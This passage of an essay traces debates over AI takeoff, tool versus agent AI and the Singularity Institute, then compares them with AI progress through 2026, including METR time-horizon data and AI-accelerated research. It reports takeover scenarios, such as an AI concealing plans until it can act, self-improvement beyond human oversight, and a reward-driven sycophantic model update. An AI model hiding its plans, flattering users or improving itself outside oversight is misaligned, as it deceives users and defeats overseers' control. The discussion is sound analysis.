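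He supported this with the theory of computation. The most general learning methods assume almost nothing about the world, so they need enormous amounts of computation. Suppose a lock has ten dials with ten digits each. A burglar who knows nothing about it may have to try 10 billion combinations, but one who knows that each dial clicks at the right digit needs at most 100 tries. Knowledge of a particular field can reduce the computation a program needs in a similar way, and a general-purpose mind gives up that advantage.

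Szabo's experience with evolutionary algorithms led him to an objection to recursive self-improvement. A program can evolve a good electronic circuit because it can simulate circuits with little computation and test millions of variants. It can't do this for most of the real world, where simulations are poor, or for itself, because the only way to find out how well a new version of a learning program learns is to run it. A seed AI would need a quick way to tell good rewrites from bad ones in order to rewrite itself a million times, and Szabo thought there wasn't one.

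Readers of his blog replied that machines with the abilities of an average office worker would change everything, whether or not anyone called them general. Others said that the market also rewards generality, since people would pay for a program that could answer any question. His own example of the economy offers a further answer, because a surgeon and a tax lawyer have very different skills but learned them with the same kind of brain. People can specialize in what they know because they are general learners. A general AI could likewise train some of its copies as surgeons and others as lawyers, and it could use a calculator just as people do.

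The division of labor is therefore weak evidence against general AI. It is better evidence against the idea that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, since others would also have excellent specialized tools, some of them for defense. Szabo was close to Hanson here. Szabo's point about testing also holds up well. It implies that the pace of self-improvement depends on how quickly an AI can check its own changes, though it doesn't rule self-improvement out. Checking a sorting routine takes seconds, while checking for good judgment about politics or war could take years.

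### A Google Maps for everything

Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good with each donation, and people kept asking him about the institute. In June 2010, he wrote on GiveWell's blog (2010) that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still didn't think the institute was a strong choice for donors.

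The following May, Karnofsky discussed his doubts with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype and who supported the institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) covers the call and the six weeks of emails that followed. Tallinn gave humanity a double-digit percentage chance of dying in an AI disaster and compared his attitude to that of a man looking for a cure for his own terminal illness. Karnofsky thought it was too early for useful research, "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

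Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn had said that working on AI safety was like defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what they imagined, in which case trying to defuse it could set it off. He thought the most likely outcome was that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would turn out not to apply at all.

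Karnofsky's main proposal was a general AI that would work like Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and shows the driver the best one. Google Maps doesn't drive the car and has no reason to deceive anyone. In Karnofsky's version, a user would give the program a goal, and it would predict the result of each possible action from a fixed set of data, score the results and report the best plan. The user could then explore the plan, change it or throw it away. Karnofsky guessed that programmers would build the part that makes predictions by working out how people predict things and running the same method on better hardware. The program would never need to rewrite itself or act in the world.

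Tallinn answered that such a machine would be one small step from disaster. Anyone could connect it to a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries that action out. His example was a master program that keeps querying the machine for which data to send over the Internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Competition would also push rival groups to let their machines improve themselves and to stop waiting for slow human decisions.

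Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. But he argued that a greedy owner with a week's lead would ask it for superweapons and have no interest in research on Friendliness. He thought the world needed security against such a person, which the institute wasn't working on.

Towards the end, Tallinn tried to state what Karnofsky had to believe for the institute's work to be worthless. Karnofsky had to be at least 99 percent sure that three conditions would all hold: the first general AI would be of the Google Maps kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody could use it to build a more dangerous one. If the conditions are independent, each needs a probability of about 99.7 percent. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10 percent, and probably below 1 percent.

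Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position. He thought it most likely that people with specialized AI tools would overtake the institute's work before anyone built a general AI. A "philosopher AI", for instance, might quickly reproduce everything the institute had discovered and go much further. This answers Tallinn's calculation, but only if AI becomes useful for such research some time before it becomes dangerous.

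### Karnofsky's three objections

Karnofsky (2012) made his case public that May in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long post on LessWrong. He raised three main objections to the institute's views and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

Karnofsky's first objection was that an AI built to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the Singularity Institute switched on such an AI, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument for its design. He wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one would risk the world on an untested theory.

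Karnofsky borrowed an illustration from the cryptographer Wei Dai, whose full comment appears in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*. Cryptographers had spent decades learning to prove that their systems were secure, yet they still sometimes found that a proof was wrong or that its definition of "secure" missed a real attack. Dai expected that proofs about Friendliness would be much harder and that researchers would not have decades to practice. Karnofsky added that even an AI with a perfect goal might have a faulty model of the world, and that the fault might not show until the AI had greatly changed its surroundings.

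Muehlhauser replied that the institute had always said Friendly AI was hard, and that not trying would be worse. Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred brilliant people would miss something, given that human values are complicated but not infinitely so. Neither reply settles whether the theory would do more good than harm. The theory would help if somebody were going to launch a powerful AI anyway, but if it led cautious people to launch one instead of waiting, it would expose everyone to a 90 percent risk of disaster.

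The second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve an aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains the calculation to its user. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked as a tool or could easily do so, so he considered tools the natural form for AI to take. People could also use a tool to solve the problem of Friendliness before anyone built an agent.

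Yudkowsky's reply was the most technical part of the exchange. He first pointed out that no program can examine every possible plan. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs more than 3,000 years to check them all. A powerful planner therefore has to decide which plans are worth considering and invent new ways of searching, and it can make mistakes in doing so that the user doesn't see.

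The explanation is another weak point. The machine might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that it will make a protein that cures cancer. Experts may not be able to check this, so the user has to trust the machine, and human judgment no longer provides the safety it was supposed to. Programmers could tell the machine to prefer plans that people understand, but that would give it a goal that involves influencing people. Yudkowsky quoted a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will soon die of it, which is true by its own prediction. He then kills himself, which satisfies the request because it ends the disease with no money spent on treatment.

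Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for human approval before acting. A car's stability control brakes a wheel without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell too quickly for anyone to approve each order. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that in his own work he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

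These replies show that a tool can be dangerous and that people will be tempted to turn it into an agent, but they don't show that tools are no safer than agents. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the comments. He rejected the idea that a sufficiently advanced tool is the same as an agent, and he did not completely deny a difference in safety. He insisted only that calling a system a "tool" did little to make the mathematics easier. Karnofsky could fairly answer that even an imperfect tool gives its user a chance to reject its plans. That chance is most valuable while the user can still understand them.

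Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario required too many things to happen together, in particular a "discrete jump" from specialized programs to a general AI far beyond human ability. He thought it more likely that specialized AI would keep spreading into new fields and change the world so much that any earlier theory of Friendliness became useless. He put the chance at over 90 percent that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

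Muehlhauser answered that the case for the institute's work did not depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks because people can copy and modify them so easily. The machines would not necessarily do what people want, but researchers could improve the odds that they would, and the research might take so long that it should start at once. These claims could all be true even if the change took decades.

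Because Muehlhauser no longer relied on a sudden takeoff, his argument for worrying about AI was easier to defend than the one the institute had made in 2001. But it weakened the institute's case for demanding proof in advance, since a gradual change would leave time for the experiments that Goertzel wanted.

### What the institute changed

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. It had few impressive endorsements, and its supporters claimed to be unusually rational without the achievements he would expect from such people. He had suggested to Tallinn that the institute test itself by producing something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation. The institute's leaders also rejected this argument, and they thought the chance was not tiny.

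Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed with much of this, especially about the past. In the comments he said that when he became executive director and called the institute's advisers, most told him nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. This made him want to say that the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". He and his colleagues had since moved its money into fewer bank accounts, which several people now checked regularly. Two former employees had stolen $118,000 in 2009. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organization, and that the people he hoped would do it had not succeeded either.

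Karnofsky welcomed the new leadership but still did not recommend the institute to donors. He spoke with its staff again in October 2013, after it had become MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the institute was now organizing research workshops and developing a mathematical theory that had come out of one of them the previous November. Yudkowsky said he would next describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps starting on Facebook.

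## How the assumptions compare with AI as it was built, 2013–2026

When the Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013, AI research was already moving away from anything the institute had planned for. Engineers were using large amounts of data to train neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all the capable AI of 2026 comes from this method. The method is closer to Leitl's picture of a short program working through a mass of data than to a seed AI.

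### Hardware and dates

No seed AI appeared by 2008, 2010 or 2020, the dates in Yudkowsky's early plans and forecasts. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) criticizes forecasts based on hardware through imaginary arguments with earlier forecasters, beginning with Hans Moravec. In a 1988 book, Moravec estimated the brain's power at 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI had not been built by 2010.

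Yudkowsky argues that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Moravec could read the available computing power off a graph, but he had no way to know the rest. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke, Moore's Law of Mad Science: the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum.

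The criticism applies to his own forecast of January 2001, when a guess about the brain helped move his date from 2025 to 2008. He still defends the reasoning behind that guess, and adds that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the physical limit for its temperature allows. He still claims that a mind could run on less computing power than the brain uses, but he no longer uses that claim to set a date.

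The old estimates can't be compared directly with the figures that companies publish today. In 2001 people asked how many operations per second a machine needs to think as fast as a person. Companies now measure a model's training by the total number of operations, which is the computer's speed multiplied by the time it runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. He adds that public estimates have typically been too high.

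A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10²⁶ operations would take the machines of the earlier debate a very long time:

| Machine | Operations a second | Time to do 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand ordinary computers, 2001 | 10¹² | 3.2 million years |
| A cluster of the same size, 2008 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 130,000 years |
| A machine at Yudkowsky's higher reduced estimate for a mind | 10¹⁴ | 32,000 years |
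| A machine at Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain | 10¹⁷ | 32 years |

Even GPT-3, a much weaker language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, would have taken the 2008 cluster roughly 400 years to train. Yudkowsky meant to program a mind by hand, which requires no such training run. The table therefore shows only that his cluster could not have produced AI by the method that worked. His own method might have needed less computing power, though nobody has made it work with any amount.

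His estimate does better as a guess about what it takes to *run* an AI. A language model does roughly two operations for each weight it uses when it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word. Take a model that uses 100 billion weights and writes 50 tokens a second, numbers chosen only for illustration. It needs

2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ operations a second,

which is the bottom of Yudkowsky's reduced range.

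Training a model takes far more computation than running it, which also creates a hardware overhang. A company that finishes a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days owns or rents computers that do about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Once training ends, those computers could run up to 1.3 million copies of the model in the example. Shulman and Muehlhauser had expected large numbers of copies to appear almost at once.

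According to Kaplan, most of the recent growth in model capabilities has come from better algorithms. This supports Yudkowsky's old claim that better ideas reduce the computing power an AI needs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so most of the ideas came from companies with enormous computers, which could run tests that a charity with a small cluster could not.

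Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that AI would arrive suddenly if the software came long after hardware powerful enough to run it. On the lowest estimates of the brain's computing power, that hardware existed by 2005. But AI improved over many years, because training the software that worked took so much computing power that it used up the surplus hardware capacity.

### AlphaGo Zero

AI systems have gone from no skill to beyond human level within days, but only in narrow fields. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves in the board game Go and played almost five million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

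Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate, because a fairly simple design had passed the human level without slowing down and without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. DeepMind had also not needed to exchange components with other developers. Hanson answered that Go was one narrow task. He thought a general AI would need a great many tools, so one excellent tool was weak evidence of how fast the whole collection would improve.

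AlphaGo Zero shows that human skill is not a natural stopping place, as Yudkowsky had insisted since 1998. But it used the same learning method from start to finish rather than redesigning itself, and it learned a game in which every attempt takes few resources and ends with a clear winner. Szabo had pointed out that most real-world problems have no such test.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, by which he meant that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this would be dramatic, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy usually grows.

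Paul Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that transforms the economy almost as quickly. Yudkowsky thought that a small difference in technology could make a very large difference in effect. Chimpanzee brains share most of the human brain's design, but chimpanzees have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Similarly, an AI that can conceal only 95 percent of its plans has a reason to wait until it can conceal all of them before acting. He also expected regulation to keep weaker AI from showing up in economic statistics, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes most of a year. He therefore expected the economy to grow at about its usual rate until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone.

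Christiano instead attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to evolution not having selected for the ability to build technology. Companies deliberately try to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to increase more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still found a small design change with an enormous range of uses, so such changes existed for AI developers to find. He allowed that networks trained on huge amounts of data might improve somewhat more smoothly because they can learn many shallow skills at once.

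By 2026 world output had not doubled in four years, let alone in one, so the economic test has not yet settled the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. They also forecast whether an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had reached the standard, with 35 points out of 42. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of the pace. However, two companies reached the standard in the same month, which fits Hanson's expectation that no project would get far ahead.

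### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that runaway growth is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not supplied the strong evidence it needs. He writes that good ideas become harder to find, that a process with many inputs slows to the pace of the scarcest one, and that physical resources run out. He adds that increases in computing power have often brought disappointing returns, with exponential increases producing only linear gains in performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting.

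Thorstad uses computer chips as an example of ideas getting harder to find. Doubling their density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about chips designed by ever faster minds can be adjusted for this increase. Over about 21 doublings, an 18-fold increase means that each doubling took roughly 1.15 times as much research as the one before. Yudkowsky's infinite series of doublings would then take 4/(2 − 1.15), or 4.7 years, instead of four. Difficulty rising at this rate would barely delay the explosion, provided that research requires only thinking and speeds up with the chips.

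Thorstad's point about scarce inputs is a stronger objection than his point about ideas, because research also needs factories, experiments and data. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, a 400-point rating lead means that the stronger player scores about ten times as much as the weaker one, so a player whose rating rises steadily has an exponentially growing score ratio against a fixed opponent.

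### What time horizons measure

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR estimates how long each of its tasks, mostly in software, would take a human expert. It has an AI attempt the tasks and fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as they get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. An AI with a ten-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert ten hours, though the AI itself may need only minutes.

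From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons have since been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. The longest rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

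These numbers are imprecise. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In March, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR put one Claude model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A systematic error in those times could still make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

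Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons may have come from AIs progressing through this easier range.

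The largest uncertainty concerns work that nobody can check automatically. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies can reward a model for each correct answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

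The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this makes a very large difference. He compares a projection based on METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. For tasks that an AI completes 80 percent of the time, he puts the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its real work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam acknowledges that some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, may be ahead of the others. Still, these objections are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which suggests that skill on well-defined tasks transfers poorly to ordinary research.

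On either set of figures, progress has been far slower than the jump Yudkowsky expected in 2001. Hanson guessed in 2008 that an AI would need about 66 doublings in a week to overwhelm the world. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, 66 doublings would take about twenty years. Hanson did not mean task length by capability, so the comparison shows only roughly how far the measured pace is from that scenario.

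### AI in AI research

A hard takeoff was supposed to begin when an AI took over its own improvement, so the share of AI research that AI does matters more than its score on any test. Current models write code, suggest ideas and run experiments for the engineers who train the next model, but they don't rewrite their own weights while thinking. Each round of improvement takes months of work and huge computers, which is much slower than a seed AI editing its own source code would be.

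Even so, AI seems to be speeding up AI research considerably. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main index of capability grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

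Outsiders cannot check most of the case for these conclusions. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows through better algorithms and through larger amounts of training computation. Suppose algorithms normally supply half of the growth and computation the other half, which continues at its usual pace. If algorithms improve *x* times as fast as before, total progress doubles when

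0.5*x* + 0.5 = 2, so *x* = 3.

Better algorithms in turn require both researchers and experiments. If both are equally important, research output rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling the output takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, and raises this to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easier ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive.

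These figures partly support both sides of the 2008 debate. A tenfold increase in research work is the kind of gain from AI that Yudkowsky expected, but it has only doubled the rate of progress, a diminishing return of the kind Hanson expected.

What happens next depends on whether the gains compound. Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at the research group Forethought, separates this question from how soon AI will automate research. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he considers the assessment strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. If, for example, experiments take up half of all research time and nobody can shorten them, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace. Anthropic's pace of progress has already roughly doubled, so such a strict limit looks unlikely. If experiments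 take up a tenth of the time, the limit is ten times the old pace, and the company would not have noticed it yet. Davidson regards such later bottlenecks as the most plausible kind.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts more emphasis on the fact that METR's assessment found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic had, however, redacted the analysis behind this finding.

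The most aggressive version of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had reached that figure. They now expect an AI in 2027 that can fully replace a company's human researchers, if nobody deliberately slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful, giving about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50 percent.

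Christiano, who argued for gradual progress in 2021, is now among the most worried. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and that he wants companies to pause. This doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier view, since a takeoff that is slow by his definition can still leave people very little time. A rise over a year or so falls between the old categories, slower than the weeks or hours of the 2001 texts but too fast for most legislatures to respond to.

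Yudkowsky's central claim about speed had not been fully tested by December 2026, because no AI was yet running the whole research process without people. In 2021 he pointed out that Fermi's reactor had been almost critical an hour before it became critical. Years of gradual improvement therefore can't rule out a sudden rise later, but they do count against his 1998 expectation that a seed AI would start to take off below human level and pass through that level without pausing. Models now match or beat experts at many programming tasks but remain weaker at judgment, and people have been able to study them during this long, uneven transition.

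Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson has changed sides. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, though they decline to predict when somebody will build one. Hanson argued in a March 2023 blog post, *AI Risk, Again*, that a local takeoff still requires several unlikely events. One system would have to find an unusually powerful way to improve itself while its rivals found nothing similar. Its owners would have to overlook what was happening, and its goals would have to change drastically as it improved.

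### One project or many

Several companies have built AI systems of similar ability, rather than the single project envisaged in the early plans. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within about a year Anthropic and Google had similarly capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a description of its training. Hanson had expected good ideas to spread. He had also expected the leader to be at most about a year ahead, though that prediction was about brain emulations.

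Public releases may make the race look closer than it is. Companies hold models that are more capable than the ones they sell, and their own engineers use them with far more computing power than customers can buy. This internal use partly supports Shulman's prediction that the first project with machine researchers would put them to work on its own product. But companies also sell AI, and Hanson was right that they would find the revenue too tempting to give up.

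Faster internal research could widen a lead. When METR included models from all developers, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.9 for Anthropic alone. If one company advanced at 1.9 times the old rate and another at 1.4, the first would gain on the second each year by half a year's progress at the old rate. That would give it a commercial advantage, but not control of the world unless the difference in rates kept growing. The measured difference may also not be real. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

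Theft could also let a rival catch up with the leading project. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft would remove secrecy, one of the few things that could have kept Yudkowsky's single project ahead.

Bill Hibbard was closest to the truth about who would build AI. He predicted in 2003 that wealthy organizations would own the most powerful machines and choose their values, while Yudkowsky was counting on a small group of exceptional programmers. Hibbard's forecast about regulation has come only partly true. He wanted the law to require every powerful learning machine to have the same value, human happiness. Governments have instead mostly asked companies to test their models and report on the risks, and the companies still decide which values to train into them.

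Lawmakers also found it hard to decide which machines to cover. Hibbard guessed at a limit of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole computer. In 2022 a single AI chip, Nvidia's H100, reached roughly that speed in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Recent rules instead count the total operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below the higher threshold. As Yudkowsky warned, better algorithms make a given amount of hardware more dangerous, so a fixed limit covers a smaller share of dangerous systems each year.

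Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's data in response, and wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Pachocki's proposal would require competing companies to agree to slow down, whereas in the 2001 design the programmers would have asked the AI itself to do so.

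### Training instead of a supergoal

Developers train current models rather than writing a supergoal into them. In pretraining, an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight to improve the model's text predictions. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for solving problems and for behaving as its makers intend. Any goals that result exist only as patterns in the weights, where engineers can't simply look them up. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such AIs as grown rather than crafted.

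The design in *Creating Friendly AI* depends on an explicit supergoal, which these models lack. Companies do write long descriptions of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution, and use them in training, but a model can explain a principle correctly without acting on it.

The critics were right about several features of these systems. Leitl expected the important content to be in data that nobody could type in. Hanson and Lenat thought an AI would need a lot of knowledge. Models did acquire it, but from human writing rather than from Cyc. Yudkowsky was right that a general way of learning would work better than entering facts by hand.

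Hibbard's proposal has the closest modern counterpart, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the model trains to score well with that network. Hibbard had wanted to reward machines through a recognizer of human happiness. The modern method has also shown a mild form of the fault Yudkowsky saw in Hibbard's plan. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably contributed to the problem. The harm was limited and OpenAI reversed the update within days, which would not have been possible in a hard takeoff.
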